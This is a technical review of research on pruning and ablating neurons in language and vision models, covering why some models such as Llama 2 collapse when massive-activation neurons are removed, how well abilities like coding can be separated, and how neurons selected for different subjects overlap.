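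No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. The expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra damage from using zero, the mean or a resampled value must therefore come from what Li and Janson call "spoofing", where the replacement gives later layers wrong information. It may resemble the value for a different text, or conflict with the output of other components.

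They measured this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zeroing, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling.

That fraction shouldn't be applied to single neurons, because the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, whose normal outputs can be far from zero. This may also be why resampling did better than zeroing here and much worse in Mistral. Li and Janson also resampled from sentences of the same kind, so their replacement values came from very similar inputs, while Pochinkov and colleagues used random or unrelated text.

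Selective pruning could adopt the idea by choosing constants that minimise the loss on the retain set, but it would then need gradients, which it otherwise avoids.

### The collapse of Llama 2

Zeroing neurons usually degrades a model gradually, but in one case the model collapsed after two pruning steps. Pochinkov and Schoots were pruning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to make it less toxic, with toxic online comments as the forget set and civil ones as the retain set. They removed 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons per step. After the first step, perplexity on Wikipedia articles had risen only from 7.90 to 7.94, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had fallen from 33.6% to 33.0%. After the second step, perplexity was above 100,000 and MMLU accuracy was 0%.

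These results are worse than random guessing would produce. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so the model was presumably no longer producing valid answers. Giving equal probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would result in a perplexity of 32,000, so the pruned model must have been confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned only attention neurons, the collapse didn't happen. They suspected the collapse came from deleting some "critical" feed-forward neurons with large activations that interact with layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each block. They didn't investigate further, but other research supports their guess.

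Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. They occur in only two of the stream's dimensions, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in a single layer, perplexity became too large to represent and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their usual values instead left performance practically unchanged. Their values hardly depend on the text, so zeroing them removes almost no information about it, and nearly all the damage comes from giving later layers abnormal inputs.

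Layer normalisation helps explain why. Llama 2 divides the vector at each position by the root mean square of its coordinates. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates is 2,600 and the others are 0.2. The root mean square is about 41, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.005. If the large coordinate becomes zero, the root mean square drops to 0.2 and the ordinary coordinates become 1, about 200 times larger. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) similarly describes how, when the large coordinates are intact, normalisation makes the vectors at these tokens sparse and nearly constant. Later attention heads attend heavily to these tokens, so a change there affects the whole text.

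### From massive activations to single neurons

Selective pruning doesn't directly delete massive activations, which are numbers in the residual stream, but it can remove a weight that produces them. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations to individual "super weights" in the feed-forward output matrix W_out. They found one in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, connecting feed-forward neuron 7890 to dimension 2533 of the stream, one of the two dimensions that Sun and colleagues identified. Deleting neuron 7890 zeroes its column of W_out, including the super weight.

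Yu and colleagues found that zeroing a single super weight in the original Llama 7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and halved average accuracy, from 70.1% to 35.1%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without the super weight, the model shifted probability towards words and punctuation with little meaning, making a comma about ten times as likely. Restoring the massive activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also affect the model in other ways.

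Yu and colleagues found super weights only in feed-forward blocks, which is consistent with pruning attention neurons alone being safe. But Pochinkov and Schoots don't report which neurons they deleted, so we can't tell whether neuron 7890 was among them. Two pruning steps removed about 3,500 of Llama 2's 352,256 feed-forward neurons, or 1%.

Differences in text length may explain why a neuron whose activation hardly depends on the text could score as specific to toxic comments. If the toxic comments were half as long as the civil ones, a sample of 100,000 tokens of toxic comments would contain twice as many beginnings of comments as a civil sample of the same size. A neuron that is strongly active mainly at the beginning of a comment would then have about twice the mean absolute activation on the forget set, whatever the comments were about.

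The timing of the collapse is also compatible with a group of neurons acting together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies four critical neurons in each of two small Llama 3.2 models. Masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude, while masking any smaller subset did only mild damage. The second step in Llama 2 may have deleted one indispensable neuron, or it may have deleted the rest of a group that the first step had begun to remove.

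### Why some models don't collapse

Pochinkov and Schoots deleted feed-forward neurons from OPT in repeated rounds and did not report a similar collapse. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the zeroing experiment on many more models, and OPT was barely affected. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
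|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Most of the models that survived have ordinary feed-forward blocks, and most of those that collapsed have gated ones. But Gemma 2 9B is gated and lost little, so gating can't fully explain the difference, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models are vulnerable. They note that massive activations build up gradually over many layers in OPT, whereas in Llama 2 they appear within a single layer. If many layers contribute, later ones may be able to rebuild a zeroed value, and probably no single neuron is indispensable.

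Even closely related models can collapse at very different points as neurons are removed. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes masking feed-forward neurons step by step in two models that process both images and text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language component descends from Llama 2, collapsed at step 5, while InstructBLIP collapsed at around step 1,200.

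The size of a weight is a poor guide to how much damage zeroing it will do. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose drastically in all five. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights in W_out, which had no effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal. But the second group included Llama 3.2 1B, where Owen and colleagues raised perplexity from 9 to more than 6,000 by zeroing massive activations, so Subramanian and colleagues probably zeroed the wrong weights, at least in that model.

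Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward blocks. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a small test published on a company blog, Wesel (2025) found candidate super weights in every such model he tried. Removing them stopped only Qwen3-MoE from producing coherent text.

A different replacement value would probably not have kept Llama 2 working. Sun and colleagues protected the model by restoring massive activations only at the few tokens where they occur, whereas a pruned neuron has the same value at every token. Replacing the neuron's activation with its overall mean would make it far too low at the start of a text, and its most frequent value is probably close to zero. It is safer to leave such neurons off the list of candidates. Yu and colleagues find them with a single run of the model, by looking for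 a layer where both the input and the output of W_out contain an extreme value. Wesel found that some of these spikes appeared with one prompt but disappeared when he averaged across a hundred prompts, so it makes sense to check several texts. Pruning in small steps also helps, because anyone who measures performance on the retain set after each step can go back to the last version that worked.

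## How well one ability can be separated from another

After each round of deletions, Pochinkov and Schoots measure the pruned model's performance on the forget set and the retain set. Plotting one against the other gives a pruning trajectory, which starts at the intact model's performance and ends close to zero on both datasets, when few or no neurons are left. The trajectory's shape between those points indicates how separable the two abilities are.

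Suppose a graph shows performance on code on the horizontal axis and performance on general text on the vertical axis, each as a share of the original. If the two abilities used entirely different neurons and pruning removed the code neurons first, the model would move straight left until its code performance reached zero, and only then move down. If both abilities used the same neurons to the same extent, the model would move along a diagonal from the top right corner to the bottom left.

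Random pruning also produces a roughly diagonal path, even in a perfectly modular network. A random 2% of the neurons contains about 2% of the code neurons and about 2% of the prose neurons, so both abilities decline together. The path is only roughly diagonal because the same damage may reduce performance more on one dataset than on the other. It is therefore more useful to compare the selective path with the random one than with an exact diagonal.

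### The separability percentage

In his 2023 technical report, Pochinkov summarised each trajectory by the area under it. He scaled the area A so that the diagonal has an area of 1. Perfect separation then gives an area of 2 or 0, depending on which of the two abilities the pruning is meant to keep. The separability percentage is the distance from the diagonal:

Separability = 100 × |1 − A|

For example, a hypothetical model might keep 90% of its performance on general text when its code performance has halved, and 60% when its code performance has reached zero. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.85, on axes that run from 0 to 1. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the scaled area is 1.7 and the separability is 70%.

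Pochinkov got about 65 to 75% for code against general text with the larger OPT and Galactica models, and about 45 to 65% with the smaller ones. Python was much harder to separate from code in general. The larger models reached about 20 to 35% and the smaller ones 0 to 20%. In the smallest models, selective pruning looked almost the same as random pruning.

Models with the same separability can lose general performance at different points along the path. A second invented model might keep 80% of its performance on general text both when code performance has halved and when it is zero. Its separability is also 70%, but it loses twice as much general performance as the first model when code performance is halved, and half as much when code performance reaches zero. Anyone who wants a usable model cares about the early part of the path, but the area gives equal weight to the part where the model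 is already badly damaged.

The percentage is also not corrected for the effects of random pruning. If random deletions hurt code more than prose, the area moves away from 1 even without selection. Pochinkov suggested correcting for this but used the uncorrected figure. He also had not yet filtered code out of the general text, so losing the ability to code by itself lowered the general score a little and made the abilities look less separable than they were.

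The result depends on the pruning method as well as the model. A better way of choosing neurons might separate the same two abilities further, so a low percentage could mean that the abilities share neurons or that the method picked the wrong ones.

### Code, Python and birds

For the 2024 paper, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned three sizes each of OPT, Galactica and Pythia (a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI), from about 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also pruned RoBERTa and two vision transformers. They pruned feed-forward neurons in the usual 50 rounds, all on a single consumer graphics card.

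In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning to remove coding ability cut accuracy on code by about 35% when it cut accuracy on general text by 5%, and by about 80% when it cut accuracy on general text by 20%. These are relative losses, so a model that started at 70% accuracy on code would drop to about 46% in the first case and 14% in the second.

Pruning becomes less selective as it continues. At first, the model loses about seven percentage points of code performance for each point it loses on general text. Between the 5% and 20% marks, it loses only about three. This would be expected if the ranking is roughly right and neurons specialise by degree, because the neurons most specific to code are removed first and the later ones contribute more to general text.

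Perplexity shows a similar imbalance. When pruning raised the same model's perplexity on code 64-fold, its perplexity on the Pile doubled. This means that the pruned model typically gave the correct token about one sixty-fourth of its former probability in code, and about half in general text. The damage to code is far greater, but the loss on general text is still substantial.

Top-1 accuracy includes many easy predictions, such as spaces and commas, which are weak evidence of whether a model understands code. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore repeated the measurement without the 50 most common tokens, counting a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's top ten. Pruning separated the abilities slightly more by this measure, so the main result is unlikely to come only from the model getting worse at predicting brackets and indentation.

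With Python as the forget set and code in many languages as the retain set, the two curves stayed closer together. Python has much in common with other languages, including loops, function calls and English variable names. The datasets may also have limited the separation, because the Python data is a subset of the general code data. The paper describes filtering code out of the Pile, but doesn't describe filtering Python out of the retain set. If a tenth of the retain set were Python, even perfectly removing the model's Python ability would lower retain performance by roughly a tenth.

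The image experiment avoided this overlap. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 56 bird classes from ImageNet and used the remaining classes as the retain set. The vision transformers' ability to recognise birds separated well from their ability to recognise everything else.

All of these compare two datasets, but a model has many abilities. *Modularity in Transformers* looks at how much the neurons selected for different subjects overlap.

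### Feed-forward and attention neurons

To compare parts of the network, Pochinkov and Schoots recorded the largest gap during pruning between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on the Pile. A larger gap means more selective pruning. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
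| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons did much better than attention neurons in three of the four models. For Pythia, the paper's text describes feed-forward pruning as marginally more effective, but its table shows attention slightly ahead. Pythia's feed-forward neurons lead by 38.7 to 37.4 after 20 pruning steps on the measure that skips common tokens. Neither difference is large enough to matter, so the two kinds of neuron seem about equally separable in Pythia.

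Pruning whole attention heads worked worse than pruning the neurons inside them. By the same measure and after the same number of steps, the gap for heads was 18.9 in Pythia, about half the gap for single attention neurons. The paper gives identical figures for OPT and Galactica, 15.1 for heads and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons, so one model's column may contain figures copied from the other's by mistake. A head might be a poor unit to delete because it contains 64 or more neurons, so deleting it to remove a few that serve code also removes the rest.

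Averaging activations over a head may also be a poor way to find the heads that matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling just five attention heads out of more than a thousand can make a model's performance on maths collapse, while its general knowledge and fluent writing stay intact. The paper finds these heads without testing each one separately, by using compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from very few measurements. Solving maths problems is a different task from predicting code, and it is easier to disrupt because one wrong step can spoil an answer. Even so, the result suggests that pruning whole heads worked poorly in 2024 at least partly because of how the heads were scored.

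### The dropout explanation

Pochinkov and Schoots noticed that Pythia, the least separable model family, was also the only one trained without dropout. Dropout sets a random share of activations (10% in the other models) to zero at every training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The researchers had expected dropout to make models less separable, because a network trained with missing neurons should spread each ability over more of them.

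They now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specific to a task, and cite an earlier finding by Pona that dropout suppresses superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and one neuron serves several features. Dropping a neuron that serves both code and prose disturbs both, so training with dropout may tend to separate the two. Neurons can be redundant and still be specific to a task. If ten neurons all do the same job, and only for code, selective pruning can delete all ten.

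The evidence for this explanation is weak because no two of the models differ only in dropout. OPT uses a different activation function from Pythia. Galactica uses the same one as Pythia, but it has no bias terms and its developers trained it on scientific text. RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Among the feed-forward results, Galactica is 6.2 points ahead of Pythia but 7.2 points behind OPT, so the two models with dropout differ more from each other than Galactica does from Pythia, which has no dropout.

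The paper attributes the advantage of feed-forward neurons in OPT and Galactica to dropout in their feed-forward layers, but the attention results fit this explanation even less well. Pythia has the most separable attention neurons of the four models. In OPT, feed-forward neurons have a 31.2-point advantage, much of it because attention pruning did so badly. Dropout in the feed-forward layers might make them more specialised, but it is less clear why it would make attention neurons harder to separate.

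Pochinkov and Schoots propose adding dropout to attention neurons to see whether this makes them more specialised, but they didn't run the experiment. One could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same data, one with dropout and one without, and pruning both in the same way.

Others have designed training to separate abilities. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed Gradient Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which isolate chosen categories of dangerous knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on or off. They found evidence that one model trained this way can approximate several models, each trained with a different category of dangerous data filtered out. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models. It supports the hope that training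 can make abilities easier to separate, but it isn't evidence about dropout in particular.

### Keeping code and removing the rest

How well two abilities can be separated may depend on which one is removed. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed their main task, keeping the model's ability on code and removing its ability on general text, mean absolute activation was no longer the best of the feed-forward scores, and some of the attention methods did worse than random pruning.

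Part of the asymmetry comes from the baseline. Suppose random pruning reduces a model's performance by 50% on prose and 40% on code. That 10-point gap is in the right direction if the goal is to remove prose, but in the wrong direction if the goal is to remove code. The largest gap that random pruning produced did in fact differ between the two directions, so the same score can be impressive in one direction and poor in the other.

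The abilities themselves may also differ. Pochinkov had found in 2023 that attempts to keep only coding ability seemed to reach a limit even in larger models, and he suspected that comments in the code were partly responsible. A model needs general English to predict comments, so removing all of its English would damage its performance on code. Predicting prose requires much less knowledge of programming. He also found that most attention neurons were more active on code than on general text. When that is true, few attention neurons are clearly specific to prose, so ranking them by ratio gives little basis for choosing which to remove.

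The reverse task resembles extracting a small specialist model from a large general one, which *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) examines. The paper finds that broad networks are hard to turn into smaller, narrow ones because skills are not confined to components that one can prune. This is consistent with the results for OPT, since a model can lose most of its code performance when its most specialised neurons are removed, even though many of the remaining neurons also help with code.

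### Tests on newer models

The 2024 experiments used models released between 2019 and 2023, most of them small by current standards, and tested their coding ability only by next-token prediction. Two later groups pruned newer models and checked whether the models could still solve problems.

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, used versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that specialise in maths or code, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They scored each feed-forward neuron by the difference between its average absolute activation on the target task and on other tasks, divided by how much its activation varied between prompts:

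S = (μ_target − μ_other) / (σ + ε)

The other tasks were everyday conversation and answering questions about a passage. Siam and colleagues mainly wanted to make the models smaller, so they removed the neurons with the lowest scores. As a check, they also removed those with the highest scores, as selective pruning does.

Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons reduced the larger maths model's accuracy on school maths problems only from 94.5% to 92.2%. Removing the highest-scoring 5% or so instead brought the models close to failure, and removing about 10% eliminated all accuracy on their target task. Performance on the other tasks stayed relatively stable. So a fairly small group of neurons is indispensable for maths or code in these models, and a simple comparison of activations can find it.

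The stability of the other tasks is harder to judge. Siam and colleagues counted maths answers as right only if they matched exactly, and they ran the models' programs against tests. For questions and conversation, they measured how close in meaning the pruned model's text was to the original's. An answer can be close in meaning and still get a fact wrong, so this measure may have missed damage that an exact test would have caught.

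A low score didn't guarantee that a neuron was unimportant for the target task either. The smaller coding model solved 62.8% of its programming problems when intact, but only 47.6% with the lowest-scoring 5.7% of its neurons removed. These figures come from a single run, but the drop is large.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) got a more troubling result in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, where they used selective pruning as a baseline for their own methods. They tested it on Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Selective pruning removed the ability to solve school maths problems while keeping the ability to write Python. But when Python was the forget set and maths was the retain set, the pruned models produced nonsense, even with only 0.01% of their neurons removed.

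Li and colleagues think this is probably because coding and maths share neurons, which would make it hard to remove coding ability without harming maths. In Gemma, they examined two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and operators, and both also responded to numbers. But 0.01% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama 2 7B is only about 35. Deleting that many neurons that merely help with both subjects should make a model worse at both, and it is hard to see why it would stop the model from writing sensible text.

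The failure looks more like the earlier collapse of Llama 2. Differences in text length may again have contributed, which would explain why the failure happened in only one direction. If the Python prompts were shorter than the maths problems, critical neurons that are mainly active at the start of a text would have ranked near the top of the list when Python was the forget set and near the bottom when maths was. Repeating the experiment with such neurons left off the list would show how much of the damage came from real overlap between the skills.

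Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and in both, every token passes through every feed-forward neuron. In a mixture-of-experts model, the selectivity score would partly measure something else. If a neuron counts as inactive on tokens that never reach its expert, its mean absolute activation is r·m, where r is the share of tokens sent to the expert and m is the neuron's average on those tokens. The selectivity score (leaving out ε) becomes

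Score = (r_forget / r_retain) × (m_forget / m_retain)

If an expert receives 20% of code tokens and 2% of prose tokens, routing alone multiplies the score of every neuron in it by 10, whatever the neuron does. Selective pruning would then tend to delete whole experts. Averaging only over the tokens that reach the expert would remove this factor and show whether the neurons inside it differ.

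## Comparing the neurons selected for many subjects

A model pruned to unlearn code can keep most of its accuracy on general text but still lose accuracy on a single subject, such as chemistry, because one subject contributes little to the average. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman looked for such losses by pruning a model to unlearn one subject at a time and testing it on all the others. They used a vision transformer (ViT) that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes, which the dataset groups into 20 broader ones, such as fish or insects. They also pruned Mistral 7B for 19 kinds of text, including emails, court opinions and biology.

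They scored and pruned only the feed-forward neurons, using mean absolute activation as the measure and all of CIFAR-100 or a version of the Pile as the retain set. For each subject, they pruned until accuracy on it had fallen by a chosen fraction (20% for text, 50% or 80% for images). The selected sets averaged 12.5% of the feed-forward neurons in the vision transformer and 3.4% in Mistral, but their sizes varied a lot between subjects (by ±6.0 and ±2.6 percentage points, respectively).

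### Damage to other subjects

In the vision transformer, the damage spread mostly to similar classes. Accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together, and the neurons selected for insects overlapped considerably with those for other invertebrates. Pruning was much less selective when the target was an 80% loss. The researchers suspect that the intact attention layers still provided a strong signal about the class.

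They tested each pruned version of Mistral on next-token prediction for all 19 kinds of text and on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the intact model's accuracy. StackExchange is a group of question-and-answer sites, many of them about programming. PubMed Central contains biomedical papers, PhilPapers contains philosophy papers, and EuroParl contains proceedings of the European Parliament.

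| Tested on | Pruned for code | StackExchange | PubMed Central | PhilPapers | EuroParl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 76 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| PhilPapers | 97 | 95 | 94 | 78 | 98 |
| EuroParl | 99 | 97 | 96 | 44 | 78 |
| Professional medicine (MMLU) | 101 | 106 | 65 | 96 | 101 |
| College biology (MMLU) | 99 | 95 | 70 | 96 | 99 |
| Abstract algebra (MMLU) | 118 | 96 | 104 | 111 | 100 |

Many of these results make sense. Pruning for PubMed Central cut the score on professional medicine to 65% of its original level but hardly affected code or parliamentary proceedings. Pruning for similar kinds of text also had similar effects. On medical genetics, the model kept 75% of its score after pruning for PubMed Central, 71% after pruning for descriptions of medical research grants, and 65% after pruning for biomedical abstracts. These results are unlikely to be this similar by chance.

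Pruning for court opinions left the score on professional law at 100%. The score also stayed at 100% after many of the other prunings, so the law exam may not be sensitive to damage of this size.

Pruning for code appears to have improved the model's score in abstract algebra, but this is probably noise. All the scores for this subject are multiples of 1/28, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the intact model answered 28 questions correctly and the pruned model 33. The exam has 100 questions with four options each, so 28 is close to the 25 expected from guessing, and a guessing model's score typically varies by about four questions. With more than a thousand combinations of exam subject and pruning, a few large gains are also bound to occur by chance. College chemistry, for example, rose to 118% after pruning for posts from a technology forum.

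The fall in EuroParl to 44% after pruning for PhilPapers is too large to explain in this way. Pruning for EuroParl itself left it at 78%, because pruning stopped at a loss of about 20%. The number of neurons deleted may explain part of the difference. If philosophy papers resemble general text, few neurons are specific to them, so pruning must remove many neurons to reach that loss and will harm other subjects too. Language may also matter, because EuroParl includes many languages besides English. If some of the philosophy papers are in French or German, pruning for them could remove neurons that EuroParl needs far more than PhilPapers does. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman report only the average size of the selected sets, so neither explanation is easy to check.

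### Overlap between the selected sets

The researchers also compared the selected neurons directly. If N_i is the set of neurons selected for subject i and N_j the set for subject j, their measure of overlap is

Overlap(i, j) = |N_i ∩ N_j| / |N_i|

The overlap from subject i to subject j is the share of the neurons selected for i that are also selected for j. It depends on the order of the subjects when the two sets differ in size. If 1,000 neurons are selected for fish and 2,000 for reptiles, and 500 are in both sets, the overlap is 50% from fish to reptiles and 25% from reptiles to fish.

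Two random sets that each contain 12.5% of the neurons would share 12.5% of their members on average, so some overlap is expected by chance. In the vision transformer, twenty sets of that size add up to two and a half times the number of feed-forward neurons, so some of them must overlap. In Mistral, the 19 sets add up to about 65% of the neurons, so in principle they could have no neurons in common.

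The effects on accuracy are also asymmetric, for reasons the formula doesn't capture. Pruning for StackExchange reduced accuracy on code to 76%, slightly lower than pruning for code did, while pruning for code left accuracy on StackExchange at 86%. A StackExchange page usually mixes code with an explanation in English, so a model that has become bad at code can still predict much of the page. Shared neurons can also matter more to one subject than to the other, but the overlap counts them all equally.

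### An untrained network as a control

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman repeated the overlap analysis on untrained versions of both models, with random weights, and found a pattern of overlaps between subjects similar to the one in the trained models. Overlap between the neurons selected for two subjects is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model learned shared mechanisms for them.

The researchers interpret the result as evidence for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018. According to this hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights already contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task about as well on its own. In their interpretation, some of the specialisation exists before training, and training refines it.

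There is a simpler explanation, which is that similar inputs activate similar neurons even when the weights are random. Suppose a neuron with random weights w is on whenever w · x is positive. If the angle between two inputs is θ degrees, the probability that a neuron that is on for one input is also on for the other is

P = 1 − θ/180

If a neuron with random weights and no bias activates on one input, it has a 50% chance of activating on a second input at right angles to the first, and an 83% chance if the two are 30 degrees apart. An untrained language model still assigns each token its own vector, so two collections of medical papers that share much of their vocabulary will tend to activate the same neurons. The selectivity score will reflect this similarity because it is calculated from activations.

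The experiment doesn't favour the lottery ticket explanation over this one. Better support for the hypothesis would be showing that the same neurons stand out in a trained model and in its own starting weights. The control used a single new random initialisation of each model, so its neurons have no special connection to those in the same positions in the trained model. The two models can have similar patterns of overlap without sharing any particular neurons.

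Other work on untrained networks suggests that selective responses can arise without learning. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of the image classifier AlexNet and still found units that responded selectively to faces (*Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*). *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes a similar finding for units that respond to the number of items in a picture.

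Training did change the overlaps, though, and these changes are better evidence of learned specialisation. In the vision transformer, the dataset's two vehicle classes shared few neurons before training and many more after it. The pictures were the same both times, so their similarity can't explain the increase. Very high overlaps between unrelated subjects mostly shrank, while overlaps within groups such as the biomedical texts stayed the same or grew. This problem also doesn't affect the accuracy results for Mistral, because an untrained model has no knowledge of medicine to lose.

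In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found a different result in untrained models. They studied Google's T5 language model and Switch Transformer, a related mixture-of-experts model, using 576 two-label classification tests. 529 involve identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, 39 involve judging whether a factual statement is correct, and eight come from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each neuron's highest activation in a text predicts the label, and selected the best 1% of neurons in each layer for each test. In the untrained models, the selected sets shared about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance. In the trained models, they shared far more, especially when both tests were of the same type.

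The untrained models may have shown no pattern here because of how the tests were designed. Two sentences that use the same word in different senses have much in common, as do a true statement and a false one made by swapping a name. A neuron that responds only to a subject's vocabulary will be active on both, so its activity won't distinguish them. This fits the idea that selectivity scores partly measure similarity between inputs, although the two studies also used different models.

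### Clusters of neurons with similar input weights

One can also group neurons without running the model on any data. Neurons with similar input weights respond to similar inputs, so they tend to be active together. MoEfication uses these weights to divide an ordinary feed-forward block into groups that resemble the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. It treats each neuron's input weights as a point and applies balanced k-means, which sorts nearby points into groups of equal size.

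Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman divided each layer of the vision transformer into 96 clusters and each layer of Mistral into 128, then checked whether the neurons selected for a subject were concentrated in a few clusters. They sorted the clusters by number of selected neurons, highest first, plotted the running total, and measured the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if the neurons are spread evenly and 1 if one cluster contains them all.

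Random selection would produce an area above 0.5, because some clusters would receive more of the selected neurons than others by chance. In the vision transformer, it would select about four of the 32 neurons in each cluster on average, giving an expected area of roughly 0.63. The untrained model is therefore a better baseline than 0.5. Clusters matched subjects more closely in the trained models than in the untrained ones. The match was strongest in the early layers of the vision transformer and in the early and late layers of Mistral, and weaker in Mistral's middle layers.

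Zhang and colleagues note that MoEfication works only on transformers that use ReLU as their activation function, and neither of these models does. Mistral's blocks are also gated, so each neuron has two sets of input weights, and two neurons can have similar weights in one set and very different weights in the other.

T5 does use ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues used the same clustering to look for "functional experts", groups containing more of the neurons selected for one type of test than expected by chance. The table shows the percentage of groups in T5 that were functional experts.

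| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Trained, clusters of similar weights | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |

Random groups in the trained model often pass because the tests are not independent. A neuron that is good at one word-sense test is often good at many others, so a group that happens to contain it gets a high count. The right baseline for the clusters is therefore random groups in the same model. The clusters do only moderately better than these for word senses, but much better for facts and language tasks.

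Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the highest-scoring clusters in T5's last four layers. Disturbing 10% of these clusters, or about 3% of those in the model, lowered average accuracy on the language tasks by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. At higher levels of disturbance, adding noise to clusters lowered accuracy more than adding it to the same number of individually high-scoring neurons, which suggests that neurons in a cluster work together. But accuracy also fell on language tasks that they hadn't used to choose the clusters, and they didn't check whether an unrelated ability survived, so the experiment shows that the clusters are important but not that they are specialised.

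In Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts, the effect was small. After brief further training on seven tasks, average accuracy was 74.5% with only functional experts available, 72.8% with only other experts, and 73.2% with no restriction. On most tasks, results varied by one to four points between runs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained both models from scratch and saved copies along the way. The ranking of experts by how well they predicted the labels had largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of individual neurons took about 75%. The ranking of experts also settled faster than that of random groups of neurons of the same size, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain the difference. The broad division of labour therefore seems to form before the roles of individual neurons are fixed.

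### Lesion experiments in image networks

Other researchers have run lesion experiments, which use ablation or pruning to study a network much as neurologists study patients with brain damage. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, an image network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They removed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by setting its output to zero, and ranked the units by how much accuracy fell for one kind of scene. These units are filters that scan the whole image, so each one performs more computation than a single transformer neuron.

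Removing the four most important units for ski resorts reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. These units detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues instead kept only the top 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%. The results were similar for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's top 20 units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

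The reverse test shows that a small set of units is nearly enough for the task as well as necessary for it, which pruning alone can't show. The ranking came from the training images and the results from new ones, so the selection didn't simply fit the test. The units that most closely matched a recognisable object were important for many scenes, as one would expect of a tree detector. A scene can depend on a small set of units even though other scenes use the same units in different combinations.

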